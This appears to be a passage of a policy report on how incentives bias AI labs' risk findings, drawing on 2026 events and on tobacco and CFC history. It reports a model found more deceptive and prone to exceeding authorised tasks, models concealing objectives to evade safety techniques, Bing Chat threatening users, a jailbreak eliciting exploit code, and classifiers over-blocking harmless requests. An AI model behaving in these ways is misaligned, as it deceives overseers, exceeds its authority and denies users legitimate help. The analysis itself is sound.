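According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on August 7 that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI later explained that it had stopped some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, by contrast, had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.

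A more expensive decision followed. On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

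A lab's own risk finding can delay a product, even when a competitor is moving ahead and both companies are preparing to sell shares. But OpenAI may not have given up much, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and selling it could have led to complaints and lawsuits. Outsiders also cannot know how often labs have released a model despite a borderline result. The case is better evidence that a lab can benefit from a finding of low risk, since OpenAI would have had a new model to sell in October if the tests had gone somewhat better.

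### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic's own judgement was not enough to let it keep selling Fable 5. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

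Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as the event that led to the order.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

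The department did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the letter's legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Officials had sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China, but none was nearly as broad as this one.

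The letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic said on June 12 that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company later tested other models on the same tasks, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

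Dozens of security executives supported Anthropic's position in a letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that they called the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. Some of them also had a stake in the matter, since security companies use these models to look for flaws.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the order before a House committee. He said that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's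 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and revised safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the original safeguards called for an emergency order, though the researchers may have reached that view only after June 12. Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, has given the public a detailed account of the evidence, while the officials who issued the order have given little more than a general assurance.

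Anthropic clearly wanted a finding of low risk in June, although in April it had advertised the hacking skills of the earlier Mythos Preview. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who blamed the company for choosing to "describe your product as a munition in every press release". But Anthropic's positions were consistent, because the underlying model could be dangerous even if Amazon's researchers had got only something harmless past the safeguards. Anyone with Amazon's report could repeat Anthropic's comparison with other models, which makes it more useful than a bare assurance.

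Amazon's preference is harder to identify because it both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. It had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, so its researchers' finding appears to go against its financial interest. But Amazon also sells competing models, and one analyst told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy". A reader would therefore not know which way to adjust the finding for Amazon's interests.

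The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a selected group of US organisations. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

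### What the withdrawal cost

Anthropic has not published a figure for lost sales, so they can only be estimated roughly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter, or $127 million a day. If Fable 5 would have earned a tenth of that, 18 days without it cost Anthropic about $230 million. The real loss was probably smaller, because subscribers were due to have the model at no extra charge until June 22, and customers who paid by the token could switch to Opus 4.8 at half the price.

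Besides 18 days of lost sales, investors had to worry that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product on a Friday evening, as it had just done. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the damage in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Its central forecast for Anthropic's value 90 days after listing stayed near $1.1 trillion. Its pessimistic forecast, set so that there was a 10% chance of the actual value being lower, fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the order was lifted.

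The order therefore made bad outcomes worse but did little to change what FutureSearch thought most likely. Anthropic went public in November, about four weeks before the forecast's central date. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the company's share prospectus still named the June restrictions as an example of government action that could hurt the business.

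Anthropic also made concessions to get the models back. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes complaints that the returned model blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, technical staff to work alongside official evaluators, and a large amount of computing power for testing and research.

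OpenAI soon faced restrictions too. On June 26 it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. It said this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a political and security risk analysis firm. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's framework for reviewing new models is voluntary in name only. If that is right, a lab that can show its models pose little risk gains permission to sell them as well as a better reputation.

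### Safeguards and customers' trust

Safeguards can burden a lab even when no government requires them. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy it admitted "carries real costs for us with customers". Mowshowitz lists this policy among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter.

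If Anthropic had concluded that the model's hacking skills were ordinary, it could have sent those staff back to their old teams, loosened the classifiers and deleted the data sooner. Many customers would have liked the product better, because the classifiers, which are meant to prevent misuse, can also flag a programmer's harmless request and send it to a weaker model.

Customers care more directly about defects that could hurt them. A hospital choosing a chatbot wants evidence that it gives sound medical advice, and a bank wants evidence that the chatbot will not leak account details. Research that finds few such failures helps the lab sell the product. Buyers of the most capable models also need to know that they will still have access next month, and after June 12 their access depended partly on what officials thought about hacking.

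Playing down a risk saves a lab money only until something goes wrong. Anthropic lost its models for 18 days despite what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. A lab with weaker safeguards might have had a harder time getting its models back.

### Lawsuits over defects

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). The attorneys general allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies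 for the whole industry.

None of these alleged failings would make ChatGPT look powerful to customers. A finding that it encourages delusions could help the plaintiffs and drive away parents, while a finding that such cases are very rare could help OpenAI defend itself. OpenAI's preference is therefore almost as clear as a tobacco company's was about second-hand smoke. When OpenAI publishes reassuring research on these harms, readers can discount it as they would other research that favors its funder.

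But reassurances alone cannot protect OpenAI, since the attorneys general are suing partly over what it told the public. If a company's internal research contradicts its advertising, the research may become evidence that the company knew about the danger, so a company in that position might prefer to have no finding at all.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, explain how this can discourage research. They quote common legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later show the documents to a jury. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case about a car's fuel system, as a precedent for companies losing in court after discussing risks internally. Their example from AI is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report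 on what had caused them.

Companies left unfavourable results from the antidepressant trials unpublished, but the FDA knew that the trials existed. If a lab's lawyers persuade it not to study a defect, nobody outside the lab will know that anything is missing.

### Spending against safety bills

A company that opposes a safety bill can benefit from evidence that the danger is small, or from a lack of evidence that it is large. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. In a letter that August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. When Governor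 Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

Not every lab took that side. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and, after legislators amended it, told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, also supported the bill. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Newsom signed it. Anthropic has since drafted its own federal bill.

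The largest sums have gone into elections. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported the launch of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in initial commitments. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. The fund said it raised $125 million in 2025. It argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

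Large donations are better evidence of what donors want than their remarks in interviews. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz evidently do not expect state safety laws to protect their companies from competitors enough to make the laws worthwhile. But Brockman was giving his own money, and a person can believe that AI is dangerous and still think that 50 states should not regulate it separately. The donations are good evidence of which laws he and the firm prefer, but weaker evidence of which results OpenAI would like its researchers to find.

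### Asking for more evidence first

A company may be able to avoid regulation by persuading legislators to wait for better evidence of danger, without having to show that its product is safe. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep the existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

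Casper and colleagues object that companies control much of the evidence that legislators would be waiting for. A developer can decide what to disclose, and technology companies employ or fund many of the researchers who study the risks. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others may have no precedent. If legislators refuse to require any disclosure until they have strong evidence, they may never get that evidence, and companies can keep selling their products in the meantime.

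The authors compare this with earlier industry campaigns that emphasised scientific uncertainty about tobacco and climate change to delay rules. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". They also found that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article calling for high standards of evidence, did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI companies or other technology firms.

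The comparison shows why a company might ask for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as part of one camp. They cite the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI. Whether companies benefit from that doubt doesn't affect how justified it is.

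The disagreement narrows once the kinds of rule are separated. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems (such as a ban on releasing certain models), from process regulation, which governs how they do it (such as a duty to register models or report incidents). They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but they object to delaying process rules, because these would produce the missing evidence. The article they criticise asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, so its argument might be compatible with many of the same process rules.

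The usual reply is that early rules can also do harm. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that European technology regulation has delayed products and discouraged investment, and that government vetting of AI models could protect established companies from new ones. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from DeepLearning.AI, raises a similar concern that a few firms could capture the process, although DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

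Casper and colleagues answer that paperwork costs very little compared with the harms AI might cause, and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this testing. This answer is convincing for a registration form, but less so for an independent risk assessment of every advanced model, which a small developer might not be able to afford.

The June withdrawal is the reply's best recent example. If Anthropic's tests were right, the government took a product away from its users over an ability available from several other models. Chris Wysopal, who co-founded the security company Veracode and signed Stamos's letter, pointed out that defenders lost access to the models along with attackers.

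But the June order was a substantive restriction, and the government imposed it without publishing its evidence. The order is a much better argument against imposing such restrictions without publishing the evidence than against requiring companies to test their models and report the results. Anthropic itself concluded that the industry needed a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is. If one had existed on June 12, officials and the company could at least have argued about the same measurements.

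## How the opposing incentives combine

Investors, regulators, customers, lawyers and prospective employees can all read the same model report, so a lab cannot easily publish one finding for investors and a different one for regulators. A result that impresses some readers may alarm others. The finding a lab would prefer on balance therefore depends on the kind of risk, which audience matters most at the time, and what the lab sells. Anthropic, for example, advertised one model's hacking skills in April 2026 and played down a jailbreak of another in June.

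### Which finding suits each audience

For each audience, the table lists the finding that would probably help a frontier lab most. "Firm" means it is hard to see how the opposite finding could help. "Fair" means labs have behaved as if they prefer the listed finding, though other explanations are possible. "Weak" means the entry is based mostly on argument.

| Kind of risk | Investors | Customers | Regulators | Courts | Recruits |
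|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability risk, such as finding software flaws | High (fair) | High (fair) | Low (fair) | Low (fair) | High (weak) |
| Defect risk, such as bad medical advice | Low (firm) | Low (firm) | Low (firm) | Low (firm) | Low (weak) |
| Deception and loss of control | Unclear | Low (fair) | Low (weak) | Low (fair) | High (weak) |
| Human extinction from AI in general | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Low (weak) | High (fair) |

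Every audience gives the lab a reason to prefer a finding of no defects. The reason is weakest for recruits, some of whom might admire a lab that admits its mistakes.

The entries for courts are also all low, because a lab's own warnings can become evidence against it. Shareholders who sue usually complain instead that the company told them too little.

The entries for regulators are the least stable. A finding that a model is dangerously capable hurts the lab if officials restrict that model in response, as they did in June. It could help the lab if they instead adopt a rule that mainly restricts others, such as the limits on openly released models that OpenAI once argued for. The lab's preferred finding can therefore change when a legislator amends a bill, even without new evidence about the technology.

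The audiences differ in what they can do to a lab, so adding up the highs and lows in a table row would not give the net incentive. A lab loses one employee when a recruit stays away, whereas the June order took Anthropic's best model off the market for 18 days. The incentive also depends on the firm, since a young lab that needs to raise money has more reason to impress investors than Nvidia does.

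### A preferred middle level of risk

When a finding both helps and hurts the lab, the lab may prefer a moderate level of reported risk. The following model is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers.

Suppose a lab chooses what level of risk to report, r, from 0 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic). It gains 8√r from attention and from rules that hold back rivals, and loses r²/4 from restrictions and liability. Each one-point increase in r adds less to the gain and more to the loss than the one before.

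| Reported level, r | Gain, 8√r | Cost, r²/4 | Net gain | Net gain if the cost rises to r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 21.2 | 12.3 | 8.9 | −27.8 |
| 10 | 25.3 | 25.0 | 0.3 | −74.7 |

The lab does best at the level of alarm, r, where a little more alarm would add as much loss as gain. The gain grows at a rate of 4/√r and the loss at a rate of r/2. These rates are equal when r√r = 8, which gives r = 4.

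A lab that reports a risk level of 4 overstates the risk if the true level is 2 and understates it if the true level is 7. The lab's incentives are the same in both cases, so an outsider who knew them perfectly would still not know which way to correct the report.

If the government becomes stricter and the cost rises to r², the best report falls to about 1.6. A lab whose true level of risk is 2 would then switch from overstating its risk to slightly understating it, even though its model is as dangerous as before.

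In this version the lab reports 4 whatever the truth is. That is too cynical, because outsiders can catch some false reports and many researchers would refuse to write them. Adding a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the report and the truth brings the report closer to the truth. With the original cost, the lab would report about 2.6 when the true level is 2, and about 6.2 when it is 7. The lab still exaggerates small risks and plays down large ones, but by much less.

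The model also covers defects. With the first term removed, the best report is 0, as it was for tobacco companies.

Whether a lab prefers a moderate finding depends on how the harm and benefit to it change as the reported danger increases, which nobody has measured. If the first hint of danger did most of the harm and extreme warnings attracted far more attention than moderate ones, a lab would do best with a finding of either no danger or extreme danger. The harm may also rise abruptly, since the June order stopped sales of Fable 5 in a single day.

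### Anthropic's share prospectus

A prospectus is a useful test because its main audience is investors. US law requires a company to file one with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. If fear attracts investors, a lab's prospectus is a natural place to look for appeals to fear.

Anthropic's S-1 became public on October 26, 2026. In it, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

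Anthropic also described a political backlash to its safety positions. It had refused a condition allowing the government to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation regardless of how the court cases ended, and that customers might delay purchases or consider other suppliers.

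Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, puts the section on risks at about 30% of the filing. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News, for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that companies going public commonly list many risks, so a section this long may not be unusual.

Companies selling shares have a legal reason to warn of dangers. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its prospectus left out something important, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. If the prospectus described a danger that later came about, the company can argue that buyers knew the risk. Another paragraph of warnings costs very little compared with the damages the company could owe for leaving it out.

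The law does much less to make a company say how likely each danger is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A statement that AI "could" pose existential risks is compatible with both that estimate and an estimate of one in a million.

This helps to explain why two careful readers came away with opposite impressions. Nolan thought these might be the wildest risk disclosures any company had made before going public. Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic closely, thought it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He noted that existential risk came up only briefly, that Anthropic treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and that it was trying to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because Nolan was comparing the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

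The prospectus therefore gives little support to the idea that Anthropic uses fear to sell its shares. If Anthropic had expected investors to pay more for a terrifying product, it would presumably have emphasized extinction more than the law encouraged. But the prospectus also does not show that Anthropic wanted investors to think the risk was low, since lawyers write these documents cautiously and most companies want to look stable when they sell shares.

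Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", in a passage quoted by Chakravorti. Even the disclosures in this document, which protect it from disappointed shareholders, could help someone injured by its models sue the company.

Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow its development unless the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a delay of its own.

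### The share price in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 at an offer price of $83. Since then, outsiders have been able to see how investors respond to news about the danger of its models. Two announcements that month look like natural tests of this.

On November 24 Axios published Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described models far more powerful than the public ones. They said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models. The report appeared at 5:45 a.m. in New York, well before trading opened.

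On November 30 Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said no particular incident prompted the decision. He called the delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also asked for new laws, including outside evaluators and a ban on training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had kept pace.

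Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. They finished the day up 15.9%.

| Date | Risk news | Anthropic | Nasdaq Composite | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 24 | Axios report on unreleased models | −6.5% | −1.5% | −5.0 |
| November 27 | Last session before the delay | +11.0% | +2.3% | +8.7 |
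| November 30 | Six-week training delay | +15.9% | +1.4% | +14.4 |

Investors may well dislike hearing that a lab's models are out of control and like hearing that the lab is doing something about it. But the first and last rows are weak evidence for this, because Anthropic's stock can also move a lot without an announcement from Amodei. In the row for November 27, it rose 11% before he had announced anything, a gain EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

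The fall on November 24 has another obvious explanation. KTBB's *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the US market* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributed the fall to fears of an AI bubble, high interest rates and the prospect of more regulation after the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections. It did not mention the Axios report. AI stocks had jumped the day before, when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and then lost some of those gains. Nvidia fell 5.9% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 11.8%.

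Anthropic did badly compared with the Nasdaq, but its performance was ordinary compared with those two companies. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the report. If investors took the report to mean that labs might stop training new models, they would also have sold shares in the companies that supply the chips and data centres, so comparing Anthropic with its suppliers would hide part of that effect.

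November 30 is even harder to interpret because Anthropic was in the news for another reason. Rumours had spread over the weekend that it had used AI to defeat common forms of encryption. By 9:54 a.m. in New York, 24 minutes after trading opened, 东方财富网's *Anthropic计划就后量子加密的安全问题发布一项公告* (2026) was relaying news that the company planned an announcement on post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Reuters also reported the plan in *Anthropic plans announcement around ‘the security of post-quantum encryption’, sources say* (2026).

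Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, credited the rumours with much of the rise in Anthropic's stock price and did not mention the delay. The research turned out to be modest. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, it slightly weakened the mathematics behind two encryption standards, and Anthropic said it posed no real-world risk to today's security. But Anthropic had done the work with unreleased Claude models, so the result was also evidence of what they could do.

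The timing of the rise provides a partial check. The shares closed at $91.88 on Friday, rose 7% (about $6.40) at the next opening, and gained roughly another $8.10 during the day to close at $106.45. More than half of the increase therefore came after the opening, when investors had already had a chance to react to the delay. The encryption story is a more likely explanation for the later part, though investors had also heard those rumours before the opening.

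Cybersecurity stocks also rose sharply. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reported gains of 10.1% for Palo Alto Networks and 8.3% for CrowdStrike. The encryption news might explain those gains, since customers worried about their security may spend more on it, but a six-week delay in training a model would not.

AI stocks generally did well that day. Alphabet rose 7.4% after analysts praised its latest model, and economic data were stronger than expected. *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (Reuters, 2026) reported that CoreWeave was up almost 9% during trading. In South Korea, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) suggested that the delay had increased trust in Anthropic, and that other investors were buying because the shares had recently been cheap. It also put trading volume at 2.3 times Friday's, but much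 of that increase came from the longer session, since American exchanges close three hours early on the day after Thanksgiving.

Economists who study how news affects a share price first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, often using several months of data. On November 24, Anthropic had been listed for only three full trading days, so nobody could yet make that estimate for its shares.

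Even with a long price history and little other news that day, the stock's movement would leave some questions open. A price responds only to what investors had not already expected, and part of the delay had already been reported. In the Axios report of November 24, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security, and the shares fell that day.

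Investors could also have welcomed the delay for several reasons. They may have inferred that the next model was extraordinarily powerful, as critics of fear-based marketing would expect. Or they may have thought that a more careful company was less likely to face another government ban, or that Amodei's proposed laws would slow its competitors. Any of these reasons would have raised the price, but they imply different things about which findings Anthropic would like its researchers to reach.

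Finally, a share price reflects what investors want, and the managers who decide what to publish may want something else. Anthropic faced pressure from people who care about safety as well as from shareholders. Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its listing, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei might have announced the same delay even if he had expected the shares to fall.

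### DuPont and the ozone layer

Older industries have a longer record, which includes companies that changed sides on regulation. In the 1970s the American chemical company DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the evidence for years and helped found an industry alliance that opposed further controls, so its preferred finding was about as clear as a tobacco company's.

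In 1986 DuPont supported international limits on CFCs, a year before governments agreed to them in the Montreal Protocol. In *There's Money in the Air*, James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe (1997) attribute this change of position largely to profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, and customers had no reason to pay more for a substitute while CFCs were still available. A worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes, in which a company with DuPont's research budget could expect to do well.

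Some Europeans suspected at the time that American companies had secretly developed substitutes. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, rejects this in his history *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). The companies had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. They also feared that the United States would restrict CFCs on its own, leaving foreign competitors free to keep selling them. An international limit was therefore better for DuPont than a national one, even without a secret substitute.

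DuPont changed its view of the science and its view of regulation at different times. On March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts in emissions. Later that month, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its commercial incentives can hardly have changed much in three weeks, so the new evidence probably mattered too.

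By late 1986 DuPont had something to gain from international limits on CFCs, but it was still resisting the conclusion that they had to be eliminated. An analyst testing DuPont's research for a funding effect would therefore have trouble choosing a date on which the company's preferred finding changed.

### Philip Morris and tobacco regulation

Philip Morris changed its position on regulation even more openly. When the FDA claimed authority over tobacco in 1996, the company and its competitors fought the agency in court, and they won in the Supreme Court in 2000. Philip Morris then spent much of the next decade supporting a law giving the FDA that authority, and Congress passed such a law in 2009.

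Rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, and the bill's advertising restrictions would make it harder for smaller brands to take its customers. This is the simplest form of regulatory moat, and the rivals' opposition suggests they took the threat seriously.

In *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco*, Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone (2005) studied internal company documents released through litigation. They concluded that Philip Morris was trying to repair its image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. The company also hoped that regulation would make it look like a responsible maker of a risky product and improve its position in lawsuits. It may also have welcomed a protected market, but McDaniel and Malone found mostly other motives.

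Even while it supported regulation, Philip Morris had reason to dislike some findings of high risk. By then it publicly accepted that smoking causes disease, so it lost little by conceding this to legislators. But it was also defending itself against a federal lawsuit that accused the industry of decades of deception, and in 2006 a judge ruled that Philip Morris and other companies had misled the public about the dangers of smoking, including second-hand smoke. An analyst who inferred from its lobbying that it welcomed evidence of harm would have been wrong about any study that a plaintiff could use.

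## What a reader can infer when the direction of bias is unknown

Historians used decades of records to work out what DuPont and Philip Morris wanted, and even then the answer depended on the date and the kind of finding. Someone reading a new model report has much less evidence about what the lab wants. If the lab may prefer either result, its findings still provide some information, but a reader has to interpret them differently from a drug company's trial, where the preferred result is known.

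### A measured level of risk

Suppose a lab tests whether its new model can break into practice computer networks, and reports that 60% of the attempts succeeded. A simple description of the report is:

report = truth + bias + noise

Noise is chance error, equally likely to raise or lower the figure. Its typical size is its standard deviation, σ. Bias is the effect of the lab's preference. It is +b if the lab prefers high figures, which has probability p, and −b otherwise. We assume for now that the reader had no view about the success rate before seeing the report, which statisticians call a flat prior.

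The reader should subtract the average bias, pb − (1 − p)b = b(2p − 1). The remaining variance is σ² + 4p(1 − p)b². The first term comes from noise, and the second comes from not knowing which way the lab leans. The second term is largest when both directions are equally likely.

The table uses a bias of 10 percentage points and noise of 5.

| Probability that the lab leans upward | Correction | Best estimate after a report of 60 | Standard deviation, one study | Standard deviation, 25 studies with the same bias |
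|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −10 | 50 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | −8 | 52 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| 0.7 | −4 | 56 | 10.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 60 | 11.2 | 10.0 |

A reader who knows the direction of the bias can remove it completely. If both directions are equally likely, the correction is zero and the standard deviation rises from 5 to 11.2. Miriam Solomon's correction for drug trials would have the same problem, because the reader would not know whether to divide or multiply.

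More research by the same lab barely helps. Averaging 25 studies cuts the noise from 5 to 1, but every study has the same bias, so the standard deviation falls only to about 10. If the studies came from 25 labs whose biases went up or down independently, it would fall to 2.2. But frontier labs answer to similar investors and regulators, so their biases are probably not independent.

If the bias is always 10 points in one direction or the other, the truth is probably near 50 or near 70. A value near 60 is only about a quarter as likely as a value near either of those. The reader should therefore report the corrected estimate of 60 as an average and expect it to be wrong by about 10 points.

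Most readers do have an earlier view, and it affects what they conclude about both the lab and the model. Suppose one reader expected a success rate of about 40%, give or take 10 points, and another expected about 80%, with the same uncertainty. Both think the lab is equally likely to exaggerate or understate the danger. After the report of 60%, the first reader should be 96% sure that the lab exaggerated, and should estimate the true rate at about 49%. The second should be 96% sure that the lab understated the danger, and should estimate the rate at about 71%.

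If both readers had known that the lab was unbiased, they would have ended at 56% and 64%. Because they are unsure of its motives, they end up 23 points apart instead of 8, and neither has made a mistake. This may explain some of the arguments over whether labs' warnings are hype. The same warning will look like marketing to people who already thought the danger was small and like an understatement to people who thought it was enormous.

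These figures hold only if the bias has a fixed size and does not depend on the true level of risk. They would not describe a lab that prefers a middle level of risk, because such a lab raises low estimates and lowers high ones.

### Yes-or-no findings and reports against interest

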